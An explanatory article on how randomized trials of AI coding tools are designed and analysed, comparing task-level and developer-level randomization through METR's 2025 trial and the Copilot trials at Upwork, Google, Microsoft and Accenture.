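# Randomizing tasks versus randomizing developers in trials of AI coding tools

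## What does a trial of AI coding tools compare, and what can be randomized?

AI coding tools use large language models to suggest code as a developer types, answer questions about a codebase, or edit files and run commands on their own. To find out whether these tools save time, researchers run randomized controlled trials, in which chance determines whether developers may use AI. Researchers can randomize by task, by developer, or by block of weeks. The choice affects both what the trial measures and how precise the result is.

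In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) told the developers they recruited that they wanted to know when AI might greatly speed up AI research, because that could create a feedback loop in AI progress. METR (2026), the nonprofit that ran the trial, also uses coding speed to calculate how much AI speeds up a researcher's whole job, so an error in the coding estimate carries over to the broader one.

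### The missing comparison

Suppose a developer fixes a bug in two hours with AI. To measure the AI's effect, we would need to know how long the same fix would have taken her without it, which nobody can observe. If she threw the work away and started again without AI, she would already know where the bug was, and the second attempt would mostly measure her memory. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a set of 33 recommendations published in May 2026, defines a treatment effect as the difference between a unit's outcome with the treatment and the same unit's outcome without it, and only one of those outcomes can be observed.

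Easier alternatives to randomization tend to mislead. Developers who choose to use AI may be more skilled or more motivated than those who don't, so comparing the two groups mixes the tool's effect with differences between the people. A developer who chooses when to use AI will probably use it for the tasks that suit it. Comparing last year with this year also includes the effects of everything else that changed in between. Asking people is easy, but *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that when staff at the AI company Anthropic estimated their own gains in informal polls, METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into them.

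Random assignment lets researchers estimate the average effect of AI without observing any task under both conditions. In an invented example, a developer has four tasks that would take her 60, 120, 180 and 240 minutes without AI and 10% less with it (54, 108, 162 and 216 minutes). The true saving is then 15 minutes per task on average. In a real trial, the researchers would see only one time for each task, depending on which condition it was assigned to.

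If we pick two of the four tasks at random and allow AI on those, six draws are possible. If we draw the two shortest tasks, AI seems to save 129 minutes per task, and if we draw the two longest, it seems to add 99 minutes. The other four draws give apparent savings of 72, 15 and 15 minutes and an apparent increase of 42. The average across all six is a saving of exactly 15 minutes, which is the true effect.

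Randomization works "on average" in this sense. A trial uses only one draw, which can be badly off, but every draw is equally likely, so neither the developer's preferences nor the researchers' hopes can bias the result. The arithmetic assumes that each task's time depends only on its own condition and that the developer finishes every task she is given, but real trials can violate both assumptions.

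### Three designs and a small example

The unit of randomization is whatever gets its own random assignment. Below, four developers have four tasks each. "AI" marks a task where AI is allowed, and "no" marks a task where it isn't.

| Developer | Task-level randomization | Developer-level randomization | Two-period crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | AI, no, AI, AI | AI, AI, AI, AI | AI, AI, then no, no |
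| B | no, no, AI, no | no, no, no, no | no, no, then AI, AI |
| C | no, AI, no, AI | no, no, no, no | AI, AI, then no, no |
| D | AI, no, AI, no | AI, AI, AI, AI | no, no, then AI, AI |

Each of the three columns contains eight tasks with AI allowed and eight without, but the experiments differ in where the stand-in for the missing observation comes from.

With task-level randomization, the method METR used in its 2025 trial, a separate coin flip decides whether AI is allowed on each of the sixteen tasks. Each developer's AI-allowed tasks are compared with her own other tasks, so her general speed matters little. The split can be uneven, as when A gets AI on three tasks and B on only one. The developers have to write down their tasks before the coin flips, since otherwise they could choose or resize the work to suit the condition.

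With developer-level randomization, A and D are randomly assigned to use AI for the whole study and B and C to work without it, so the trial compares different people. If A and D happen to be fast, their speed will look like an effect of AI, and giving the same four developers more tasks won't fix this. The advantage is that no developer has to switch between working with and without AI.

In a crossover design, each developer works for one block of time with AI and one without, and only the order is randomized. Developers A and C use AI in the first block, and B and D use it in the second. If everyone gets faster in the second block for some unrelated reason, the speedup affects both conditions. Each developer is again compared with herself, but now across two periods.

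Researchers can also randomize whole teams. Developers on a team talk to each other and share code, and someone with AI may pass its output to a colleague who is supposed to be working without it. Assigning the whole team to one condition keeps such exchanges within that condition, but leaves fewer units to randomize. If A and B form one team and C and D another, the example has only two units.

The kind of task can also determine whether a trial randomizes tasks or people. In the pilot that METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes, every participant had eight hours of active human time to make the same training script run faster. Nobody can approach the same problem fresh twice, so the pilot had to randomize people. It assigned each participant to one of two AI models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, and had no condition without AI.

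### The target effect

A trial can't estimate "the effect of AI" until it defines the exact comparison it will make, which statisticians call the estimand. The estimand specifies the people, the tasks, the AI tools available, the alternative to those tools, the outcome, and how much participants use AI before the outcome is measured. "AI makes developers faster" leaves out almost all of this. A usable estimand would be the average change in completion time when experienced maintainers are allowed to use current AI tools to fix bugs in their own projects, compared with using no generative AI, during their first month with the tools.

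Developers in the AI-allowed condition may use the tools but don't have to, so a trial that compares tasks by assigned condition estimates the effect of permission, known as the intention-to-treat effect. This differs from the effect among people who use AI when they have the chance. For a manager deciding whether to buy licences, the effect of permission is probably more relevant, since some of the staff won't use the tool.

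The choice of design can change what a trial estimates without anyone noticing. A trial that randomizes tasks estimates the effect of AI on one task for a developer who has AI on about half of her other tasks. One that randomizes developers for three months compares three months of work with AI to three months without it, including any skills developers gain or lose in that time. The two designs could give different answers even if both trials were very large and perfectly run.

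*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends deciding which effect to estimate before collecting data, because researchers who don't can drift toward whichever one gives the more striking result. It also warns that an average effect near zero may hide large gains for some people and large losses for others.

### Standard error, confidence interval and power

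The six draws in the example gave six different estimates of a true saving of 15 minutes. They typically missed it by about 74 minutes, measured as a standard deviation. This is the standard error, the typical distance between a trial's estimate and its average over reruns with fresh draws. A trial with a standard error of 74 minutes is too imprecise to measure a 15-minute effect, whatever estimate it produces. As a rule of thumb, four times as many independent draws halve the standard error, so it matters a lot whether the draws are tasks or people.

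Researchers running a real trial have only one draw, so they have to estimate the standard error from the scatter in their data. They then report a confidence interval, usually the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If they repeated the trial many times and built the interval the same way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. An interval running from a large saving to a modest loss leaves open whether AI helps or hurts, and shouldn't be read as showing that AI makes no difference.

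Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the example of a study with 30 people per condition and a true effect of 0.4 standard deviations, and puts its power below 20%. That figure is consistent with the strict threshold the guidelines set for new claims, which requires a difference so large that chance alone would produce it at most once in 200 trials. At the more common threshold of one in 20, a standard calculation puts the study's power at about one in three, so it would probably miss the effect at either threshold.

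Low power also means that the estimates that reach statistical significance are mostly exaggerated, because only a large estimate can be significant when the standard error is large. For the developer above, a trial that happened to draw her two shortest tasks would give an estimated saving of 129 minutes, more than eight times the real saving.

### Time, speed and the word "uplift"

Becker and colleagues define the change in completion time as

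change = (mean time with AI allowed ÷ mean time with AI disallowed) − 1.

A value of −50% means tasks take half as long when AI is allowed, zero means no difference, and +100% means they take twice as long.

People often call this quantity a "speedup", but speed is work divided by time, so the percentages don't carry over. To convert, divide 1 by the time ratio:

relative speed = 1 ÷ (1 + change).

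If tasks take 19% more time, the developer works at 1 ÷ 1.19, or about 0.84 times her former speed, which is 16% slower. If they take 18% less time, she works at 1 ÷ 0.82, or about 1.22 times her former speed, which is 22% faster. The difference between the two percentages widens as the effects grow. "80% less time" and "five times faster" may describe the same result, so comparing trials requires knowing which scale each one uses. Becker and colleagues concede in a footnote that their use of "speedup" for a change in time is "a mild abuse of language".

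The objection to "uplift", the other common name, is more serious. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids it as a main label because it presumes a benefit, while AI access may also leave performance unchanged or make it worse. The guidelines prefer "treatment effect", which can be positive or negative. They also note that organisations use "uplift" for different things. The UK AI Safety Institute used it for how bad actors might use AI to do harm, while OpenAI has used it for changes between versions of a model. The guidelines suggest that the word itself can bias a trial, which is hard to show, but its ambiguity is clear, and METR's pilot adds to it by measuring "uplift" between two AI models.

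### Why researchers take logarithms

Most tasks are short but a few take a day, so one ten-hour task can greatly change the average time, in minutes, of whichever group it is in. AI also seems more likely to reduce task times by a percentage than by a fixed number of minutes. If AI cuts a 30-minute task to 24 minutes and a 300-minute task to 240, it saves 6 minutes on the first and 60 on the second, but 20% on both.

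Logarithms deal with both problems. They shorten the long tail and turn ratios into differences, so each of those two savings becomes a drop of 0.223 on the natural log scale. Researchers can therefore estimate one average difference in log time between the conditions, usually written β, and convert it to a percentage change with exp(β) − 1. Here β is −0.223, which gives −20%.

The same conversion applies to the confidence interval. With a hypothetical standard error of 0.10, the interval for β runs from −0.419 to −0.027, which becomes −34% to −3%. The converted interval extends 14 percentage points below the estimate and 17 above, so an asymmetric interval around a percentage doesn't indicate a mistake.

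Using logs also avoids a contradiction that can arise from averaging ratios. Suppose two tasks would each take an hour without AI, but with AI one takes half an hour and the other takes two hours. The time ratios and the speed ratios both average 1.25, so AI seems to make tasks take 25% longer and also to make work 25% faster. On the log scale, the halving and the doubling cancel, so the average effect is zero.

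Whether zero is the right answer depends on the target effect. The developer in this example spent two and a half hours on two hours' worth of work, and the extra 25% would matter to someone paying her by the hour. As Becker and colleagues note, exp(β) equals the ratio of mean times only if the scatter that the model leaves unexplained does not depend on whether AI is allowed. If AI makes times more variable, with some tasks finished almost at once and others greatly delayed, the log analysis will make AI look better than the total hours do.

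## How did METR's 2025 trial randomize tasks within developers?

Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks on their own projects for METR. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI. Becker and colleagues found that tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed. The developers had expected AI to reduce completion time by 24%.

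### From issue list to reported time

METR recruited developers through its professional networks, Reddit forums and the GitHub profiles of people who contribute to popular projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had about 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour. It decided against paying a bonus for each finished task, which could have led developers to split their work into smaller pieces or lower their standards.

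Each developer first listed issues, which are entries in an open-source project describing a bug to fix, a feature to add or other work. METR asked for at least ten issues, totaling 20 to 40 hours of work and ideally taking no more than two hours each. The issues had to be real work that the developer wanted to contribute anyway. The developer forecast how long each issue would take with and without AI.

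METR assigned the issues to conditions only after that. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI chat and agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR provided subscriptions and a short live training session. When AI was not allowed, developers had to avoid all generative AI, including autocomplete based on language models, but could still use search engines.

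The developers worked through their issues in any order they liked, so they could have saved their best hours for one kind of task. They usually recorded their screens. When they finished an issue, they submitted a pull request (a proposed change to the project's code), which another developer typically reviewed. They then reported how long they had actively worked before the review and how long they had spent on changes afterwards. The completion time is the sum of the two, so it excludes time spent waiting for a reviewer.

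Self-reported times are a weak point because the developers knew which condition each issue was in. Becker and colleagues checked the reported times against the screen recordings. The length of the recordings implied a 25% increase in completion time, and the reported times for the same issues implied 24%.

Another 27 issues had not been reviewed when the study ended, so the researchers filled in the average post-review time for each issue's condition, which was 15 minutes with AI allowed and 9 without. They also tried assuming an hour for each unreviewed issue in one condition and no time for those in the other. The slowdown was 14% or 23%, depending on which condition got the hour, so the missing reviews can't explain the result.

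### Why the list comes before the coin flip

Several earlier experiments on real programming work measured output by counting lines of code, commits or pull requests. AI can raise all three without anyone getting more done. If a developer used to submit six hours of work as one pull request, and with AI she submits the same work as three, her measured output triples even though she has saved no time. Having developers define their tasks before the coin flip prevents this.

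Writing the list first also keeps the coin flip from influencing the forecasts, so researchers can use them to measure how hard each task was. A developer who already knew that she couldn't use AI on a task might forecast a longer time out of annoyance.

A fixed list of issues doesn't fully determine the amount of work, however. An issue that asks for a new feature may leave open how many tests to write or how much to document. On AI-allowed issues, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour, although the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). If the extra lines were extra work, that would explain part of the slowdown. Becker and colleagues found some evidence against this, since developers who said that AI had expanded the scope of their issues were slowed down less than those who said it hadn't. But this evidence relies on the developers' own judgement of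 what they would have done without AI.

### One developer's nineteen tasks

One of the 16 was Domenic Denicola, the only active maintainer of jsdom, which reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript. He put together 19 work items that he expected to take two hours or less, and worked on them over weekends from mid-March to late April 2025. The draw allowed AI on nine and disallowed it on ten. (The trial's published data list 17 jsdom issues, eight with AI allowed and nine without, so the two counts differ slightly.)

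A few of the items formed natural pairs. Two were small updates to the code that reads web addresses, and AI was available for only one of them. Denicola had also split an unfinished draft for displaying a type of graphics into two parts, and one part was assigned to each condition.

Most of the items had no such partner. Three of them bundled many small issues: tests for 24 known bugs, tests for 11 others, and a set of eight features related to browser events. Randomization put all three in the AI-allowed condition, which happens one time in eight. The difference between Denicola's average times with and without AI would therefore partly reflect the difference between large batches of repetitive work and single fixes.

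His forecasts were also often far off, in both conditions:

| Task | Condition | Forecast | Actual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance optimization | AI-allowed | 30 minutes | 4 hours 7 minutes |
| Writing many tests | AI-allowed | 1 hour | 4 hours 20 minutes |
| Fixing a bug | AI-disallowed | 20 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Infrastructure work | AI-disallowed | 1 hour | 1 hour 30 minutes |

The first two rows don't show that AI slowed the work, because nobody knows how long those tasks would have taken without it. Nineteen tasks are too few to separate AI's effect from this much variation, so the trial had to pool tasks from all 16 developers.

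### The regression

Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with a regression, which finds the values of α, β and δ that best fit all the tasks at once:

log Tᵢ = α + β·AIᵢ + δ·log Fᵢ + εᵢ

- Tᵢ is the time the developer reported for issue i.
- AIᵢ is 1 if the developer could use AI on the issue and 0 if not.
- Fᵢ is the developer's forecast of how long the issue would take without AI.
- α is a baseline that applies to every issue.
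- δ is how closely actual times follow the forecasts. If δ is 1, an issue with twice the forecast takes twice as long. If δ is 0.8, it takes about 1.74 times as long.
- β is the average difference in log time between AI-allowed and AI-disallowed issues with the same forecast.
- εᵢ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained, such as a bug that turned out to be trivial.

A 19% increase corresponds to a β of about 0.174. If we set α to 0 and δ to 1 for simplicity, the model predicts that an issue with a one-hour forecast takes 60 minutes without AI and 71 minutes with it. Denicola's bug fix, which took 6 minutes instead of 20, has an ε of log(6/20), or −1.20. His infrastructure task has an ε of log(90/60), or 0.41. Both are much larger in magnitude than the effect the trial was designed to measure.

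Leaving out the forecast wouldn't bias β, because the coin flips don't depend on difficulty, but it would make the estimate less precise. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 for AI-allowed issues and 0.59 for AI-disallowed ones. If a correlation of 0.6 also holds for the logs, the forecast explains about 36% of the variation and cuts the standard error by a fifth. Matching that precision without the forecast would take about 56% more tasks.

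Every developer worked in both conditions, but the main regression has no separate baseline for each developer. It pools all the issues and uses the forecasts to account for differences in speed, since a slow developer who knows she is slow will forecast longer times. Becker and colleagues also tried a version with a baseline for each developer and got a similar result, because those baselines explained very little once the forecast was included.

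### A slowdown that nobody predicted

The developers completed 136 AI-allowed issues and 110 AI-disallowed ones. A fair coin produces a split at least this uneven about one time in ten, so the imbalance isn't suspicious. For the 19% increase in completion time, METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of +2% to +39%, which treats the issues rather than the developers as the independent observations. On the log scale, this implies a standard error of about 0.08, so the estimate is a little more than two standard errors from zero. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that these developers were slower with AI allowed, but its estimate of how much slower is imprecise.

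After the study, the developers still thought AI had saved them 20% of their time on average. METR also described the study to 34 economics experts and 54 machine learning experts and paid them more for more accurate predictions. Their predictions were further off, with the economists predicting a 39% saving and the machine learning experts 38%.

METR (2025) noted that the evidence that people overestimated AI is stronger than the evidence for the slowdown itself. The result is about five standard errors from a 20% saving, if we ignore the uncertainty in the developers' own estimates, but only about two from no effect. METR still put the slowdown in the title of its main chart because it was confident in the measurement and thought a title about overestimation would undersell the result.

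The developers seem to have known which tasks suited AI better, but to have overestimated its benefit on nearly all of them. They saw no slowdown on the issues where they had forecast time savings of a third or more, and the slowdown grew as the forecast savings shrank.

The developers could stop using AI whenever they wanted, but they thought it was helping, which may explain how optional tools could slow them down. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study ended, so a few may have accepted slower work because it was easier. Becker and colleagues received mixed reports on this and left the question open.

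### Why the raw difference was 34%

If we ignore the forecasts and divide the average time on AI-allowed issues by the average time on AI-disallowed ones, AI seems to increase completion time by 34%. Becker and colleagues attribute the gap between 34% and 19% to chance in the random assignment. Developers forecast that the AI-allowed issues would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the AI-disallowed ones. They made these forecasts before the issues were assigned, so AI can't have caused the difference. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 28% of the time.

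The AI-allowed issues therefore looked about 9% longer before anyone started work. Dividing 1.34 by 1.09 gives about 1.23, a rough adjustment that removes most of the gap.

The rest of the difference seems to come from the choice of average. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reanalysed the public data and found a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on the target effect. The log regression gives 19%, which describes the typical proportional change. The 24% fits the ratio of average times, adjusted for task difficulty, which gives long tasks more weight. On this reading, the fall from 34% to 24% corrects for a chance imbalance in difficulty, while the fall from 24% to 19% comes from estimating a different average. Lijo prefers the ratio because managers want to know the total hours they will save. By that standard, the headline figure of 19% slightly understates the slowdown.

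None of these figures gives the share of tasks on which AI helped. Suppose one task would take one hour without AI and another would take three. If the first takes two hours with AI and the second takes four, AI slows down both. If the first takes four hours and the second takes two, AI speeds up the second. The average increase is an hour either way, so the two cases look the same in a trial where developers do each task only once. Lijo calculates that AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the trial's issues.

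### The block randomization that METR abandoned

METR had first tried to prevent unlucky draws with block randomization, which sorts tasks into small groups and allows AI on a fixed share of each group. The developer in the earlier example has four tasks that would take 60, 120, 180 and 240 minutes. If we pair the two shortest tasks and the two longest, and allow AI on one task chosen at random from each pair, the AI tasks can't be the two shortest or the two longest. The average estimate is still a saving of 15 minutes, but the standard error falls from 74 minutes to 40.

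METR assigned 25 early issues with a block scheme, but the developers' lists turned out to be too short for it. Blocks need several comparable tasks available at the same time, and a short list may not contain enough. METR switched to independent coin flips and kept the 25 issues in the analysis. Excluding those issues gives a slowdown of 20%, so the change of method had little effect on the result.

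The regression partly corrects the imbalance afterward by comparing tasks with similar forecasts. Blocking would have limited the imbalance from the start, and the raw and adjusted results would probably have been closer.

### Did the developers follow the rules?

METR had people label what developers were doing in a sample of the screen recordings. In 16.4% of the 44 usable recordings of AI-allowed work, the developer never prompted an AI model. The rules permitted this because AI was optional, and these developers may still have used AI autocomplete, which was running on the vast majority of AI-allowed issues. In three of the 54 labelled recordings of AI-disallowed work, the developer used AI anyway, in at least one case apparently by accident.

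Developers sometimes didn't use AI when it was allowed and sometimes used it when it wasn't. Both make the two conditions more alike, which would normally push the estimate towards zero. Developers prompted AI in about 84% of AI-allowed recordings and used it in about 6% of AI-disallowed ones, a difference of 78 percentage points. If permission affects completion time only through this use, dividing β by 0.78 gives roughly 0.22, or a 25% slowdown on the tasks where permission changed what the developer did. Counting autocomplete as AI use would bring the slowdown back towards the original estimate of 19%.

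The recordings may not be typical, since METR had the shorter ones labelled first. METR had also removed one developer for widespread cheating in his first set of issues, so the 6% covers only the developers who stayed. Removing all of a developer's issues doesn't bias the comparison for the others, but it restricts the result to people willing to follow the rules.

### A result about early-2025 tools

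The developers completed most of the issues in February and March 2025, before the release of Claude 4 Opus or Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also worked on large, old projects they knew extremely well, where an AI tool added little to their knowledge and often failed to follow unwritten conventions. Becker and colleagues found moderate evidence that AI slowed developers more on the kinds of task they knew best, and said that their results were compatible with large time savings on new projects or unfamiliar code.

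METR also expected that more reliable AI could speed up the same developers on the same projects. Its later data do point towards a speedup, but selection effects make the size very uncertain.

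## What have trials that randomized developers measured?

Between 2022 and 2024, several companies ran trials that randomized developers, and the headline results all favored AI. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) gave freelance programmers a single task. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave engineers at Google a harder one. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) counted the code changes that developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer submitted in their ordinary jobs.

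| Trial | Unit of assignment | Developers | Length | Outcome | Estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Individual | 95 | One task | Completion time | 56% less (21% to 89% less) |
| Paradis and colleagues | Individual | 96 | One task | Completion time | 21% less (40% less to 3% more) |
| Cui and colleagues, Microsoft | 616 as individuals, 1,130 in teams | 1,746 | 8 months | Pull requests per week | 27% more (2% to 53% more) |
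| Cui and colleagues, Accenture | Individual | 320 | 5 months | Pull requests per week | 18% more (19% fewer to 55% more) |
| Cui and colleagues, third firm | Team | 3,054 | 6 weeks | Pull requests per week | 54% more (30% fewer to 138% more) |
| Cui and colleagues, all three | Mixed | 4,867 after exclusions | | Pull requests per week | 26% more (6% to 46% more) |

The AI tools in these trials mostly completed code as developers typed. None could work through a whole task alone the way coding agents now do, so the estimates apply to an earlier generation of tools.

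### One small web server

Peng and colleagues hired 95 programmers through Upwork, a freelancing site, in May and June 2022. They randomly assigned 45 to use GitHub Copilot and 50 to work without it. Everyone had to write the same simple HTTP server, a program that answers requests for web pages, in JavaScript. The trial measured the time from when a participant copied the starting files to when a submission first passed all 12 tests. Participants earned more for finishing faster, from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

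The Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the other group took 161. The paper's "55.8% faster" means that the Copilot group took 55.8% less time, so it worked about 2.3 times as fast.

The average times cover only the people who finished, 35 in each group. The trial assigned Copilot at random, but the finishers in the two groups may still differ in skill. About 78% of the Copilot group finished, compared with 70% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If Copilot helped some weaker programmers finish who would otherwise have given up, their slow times raised the Copilot group's average, and the trial understated the time saved.

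The participants also underestimated Copilot. Those who had used it guessed that it had raised their productivity by 35% on average, and those who had only watched a one-minute video about it gave the same average estimate. METR's developers overestimated AI, but this trial shows that not all developers do.

### A task for Google engineers

Paradis and colleagues wanted a task closer to ordinary company work, so in the summer of 2024 they gave 96 Google engineers an unfinished change spanning ten files and 474 lines of code. The engineers had to turn it into a service that logs messages, then update the tests and build files. Google trained everyone on three AI features, which completed code, adapted pasted code to its new location and wrote code from a request in plain English. It then randomly assigned half of the engineers to turn the features on and half to turn them off.

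The average time was 96 minutes with AI and 114 without, a reduction of 16%. On the log scale, the difference was larger and statistically significant (p = 0.038). The researchers preferred an estimate that adjusted for how much the engineers normally coded, how senior they were and how often they used AI. That estimate was a 21% reduction, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.086).

The adjustment corrected a chance imbalance. In the AI group, 44% of the engineers normally spent at least five hours a day coding, compared with 28% in the other group. These engineers took about 32% less time than the others, after accounting for whether they had AI. In a model that ignored this difference, AI seemed to reduce time by 26%. The imbalance is enough to explain nearly all of the drop from 26% to 21%.

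Google's estimate is well below the Upwork trial's, which Paradis and colleagues think is mainly because they recruited a different population. The freelancers probably varied more in experience and skill. But the two intervals overlap, and the estimates differ by less than two standard errors, so chance could account for much of the gap. Both trials also had a possible conflict of interest. Three of the four researchers on the Upwork trial worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which makes Copilot, and Google was testing its own tools.

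### Which developers did the three companies randomize?

Companies ran the trials that Cui and colleagues analyzed to decide whether to adopt Copilot. Each company ran its experiment in its own way and then shared the data. Nobody registered an analysis plan in advance.

Starting in September 2022, Microsoft randomized 616 developers individually and another 1,130 by team. Teams averaged 6.2 people, so there were about 180 of them, and the trial had roughly 800 separate random assignments for its 1,746 developers. Accenture randomized 320 developers individually in July 2023 and gave Copilot to 61% of them. The third company invited teams in a random order during the autumn of 2023. Everyone had access within six weeks, so there was no permanent group without AI.

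The outcome was the number of pull requests each developer submitted per week, which was extremely noisy. Developers at Microsoft averaged 0.86 a week before the trial, with a standard deviation of 1.49. They submitted none in 63% of weeks, and developers at Accenture submitted none in 87%. One developer at Microsoft submitted 892 in a single week, presumably using a script.

Cui and colleagues got their overall estimate of 26% by averaging the three companies' results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Microsoft's result has about 64% of the weight and Accenture's has 30%. The third company supplied more than three-fifths of the developers, but its result has only 6% of the weight because its groups differed in access to the tool too briefly to give a precise estimate.

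Accenture had also started an earlier trial in April 2023 but abandoned it after layoffs removed 42% of the participants. The remaining data give an estimate of 39% fewer pull requests, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Data on who used Copilot were incomplete, so Cui and colleagues left this trial out of their main result. Including it would lower the overall increase from 26% to 21%.

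### Being offered AI and using it

At Microsoft, developers assigned to the AI group received an email inviting them to sign up for Copilot. Only 8.5% of the group did so in the first two weeks. Two reminders in February 2023 raised the share to 42.5%, but Microsoft ended the trial in April, when developers without access began asking for it. The two groups therefore worked in nearly the same way for most of the trial.

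Offering Copilot had a small effect when the groups are compared as assigned. Before the control groups got access, developers at Microsoft and Accenture who had been offered Copilot submitted 4.7% more pull requests than those who hadn't, with an interval from 2% fewer to 12% more.

Cui and colleagues also estimated the effect on the people who used Copilot. They used the random offer as an instrumental variable, which means they relied only on the differences in Copilot use that the offer had created, rather than comparing people who chose Copilot with people who didn't.

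A simplified version of the method divides the offer's effect on output by its effect on adoption. During the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, the offer raised pull requests by 3.9%. The paper's figures imply that it raised the share of developers who had tried Copilot by about 18 percentage points on average over those weeks. If the offer affected only the developers who took it up, their pull requests must have risen by 3.9% ÷ 0.18, or about 22%.

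The division scales up the standard error too, from 3.8 to 22 percentage points, so it doesn't make weak evidence any stronger. Dividing requires assuming that the offer had no effect except through Copilot. That assumption seems reasonable when the offer is just an email, but less certain at Accenture, where developers also got a training session and managers encouraged their teams to use the tool.

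The estimate applies only to developers whom the offer persuaded to try Copilot. Cui and colleagues point out that these developers could benefit more or less than average. Junior developers who still read every email might gain more, while people who write little code might have more time for such emails and gain less. The researchers also counted anyone who had tried Copilot once as a user from then on, even if they later stopped using it.

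For Microsoft and Accenture together, this method gives a 20% increase among users, with an interval from an 8% decrease to a 48% increase. The headline figure of 26% covers a longer period. For that figure, Cui and colleagues also gave more weight to weeks in which many more people had tried Copilot in one group than in the other, because those weeks are more informative. Without the weights, the estimate for all three companies is 19%, and the interval again includes zero.

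The weighting is sensible, but it makes the evidence for a positive effect depend partly on a choice the researchers made when they already had the data. If Copilot improved during the trial, giving extra weight to the later months at Microsoft would also shift the estimate toward the effect of a better tool.

An estimate of an offer's effect can become outdated as more people accept the offer. By January 2024, 76% of the developers Microsoft had offered Copilot first had tried it, far more than during most of the trial. Cui and colleagues therefore argue that the effect on users may be a better guide for managers than the 4.7% effect of the offer, which reflects a time when few people had heard of such tools.

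### Timing one task or counting output

METR could time its developers on their own tasks because each developer worked in both conditions. When each person works in only one condition, differences in average time per task may come from differences in the tasks. AI can also change which tasks people choose and how they divide them. Researchers could ask everyone to list their tasks before the random assignment, as METR did, but the lists would run out long before an eight-month trial ended. Trials that randomize developers either give everyone the same tasks or count what the developers produce.

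With a fixed task, everyone faces the same difficulty, and automatic tests can determine when they have finished. But a trial in which 95 people do one task samples 95 developers and only one task. Copilot may have been especially good at simple web servers, since programmers have published many of them, and hiring another thousand freelancers to do the same task wouldn't show whether it was. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) argues more broadly that assigned tasks can't show whether developers get more done in their actual work.

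A fixed task also ends when the code passes its tests, whereas real code needs maintenance for years. Borg (2025) describes an experiment designed to measure part of that later work. In its first phase, participants extended a Java web application with or without an AI assistant. In the second, new participants were randomly assigned one of the resulting versions to develop further without AI. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) likewise had people build websites, then tested how well they understood their code and asked them to extend it. Coding agents made them more productive but left them with a poorer understanding of the code.

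Counting output avoids the need for an artificial task and includes changes in what developers choose to do. Suppose a developer spends a 40-hour week building four features that take ten hours each. She would like to write tests too, but each takes four hours, so she writes none. AI doesn't help with the features, but it cuts the time for a test to one hour. She now builds three features and writes ten tests in the same week.

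A task-level trial that used her original list of features would find that AI saves no time, which would be correct for those features but would leave out the new tests. Her number of pull requests would rise from 4 to 13, assuming one for each piece of work. But she isn't more than three times as productive, since the ten tests would have taken her 40 hours before and might be worth less than the feature she gave up.

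Developers report changes of this kind. For *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) surveyed Microsoft employees who had attended an event about coding agents. One had split a huge test project into five files, a change they said they would never have taken on before. Others were prototyping ideas, updating documentation or working on several things at once. METR's trial could include such work only if a developer had already put it on the task list.

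Counts can also rise just because developers split their work into smaller pieces. Cui and colleagues reply that each company has its own conventions about how much belongs in a pull request, and that these probably change slowly. That is a fair defense for a few months of code completion, but a weaker one for agents that can prepare an entire pull request, because those agents may change the conventions.

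Other counts have similar problems. The same trials found 38% more builds (attempts to turn code into a working program) but only 14% more commits (smaller saved changes). Some of the extra builds may have been trial and error. The share of builds that succeeded fell by 17% at Accenture, although Microsoft saw no clear decline.

Pull requests are also hard to compare between companies. Accenture's developers submitted about one every eight weeks, partly because they were changing clients' live systems and each change had to pass several reviews. Cui and colleagues therefore compared percentage changes within each company. This accounts for differences in how often developers submit pull requests, but a 20% increase at Accenture may still represent a different amount of work from one at Microsoft.

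### Trials of coding agents

As of early October 2026, nobody seems to have published results from a trial that randomized developers to do their ordinary work with or without coding agents. The closest trial with a group that had no AI is *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, which ran at a large Indian IT services company in July and August 2026. It randomly assigned employees to work with no AI, with GitHub Copilot limited to Claude Haiku (a small Anthropic model), or with Copilot that also included the stronger Claude models.

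Participants worked for two blocks of three and a half hours, with seven programming tasks in each. They added features to an internal application whose code had never been online, so the models couldn't have seen it in training. Their work was graded with hidden tests. Using 14 tasks should make the result depend less on any one of them. But even with current models, a one-day trial with fixed tasks can't show what developers would choose to work on over several months. The results of this trial do not appear to be public yet.

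The best evidence on agents in ordinary work comes from a study without random assignment. Murphy-Hill and colleagues followed Microsoft engineers who started using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in early January 2026. They used the output of colleagues who never adopted either tool to predict how many pull requests the adopters would have completed without them. The adopters completed 24% more than predicted over the next four months (interval 14.5% to 33.7%).

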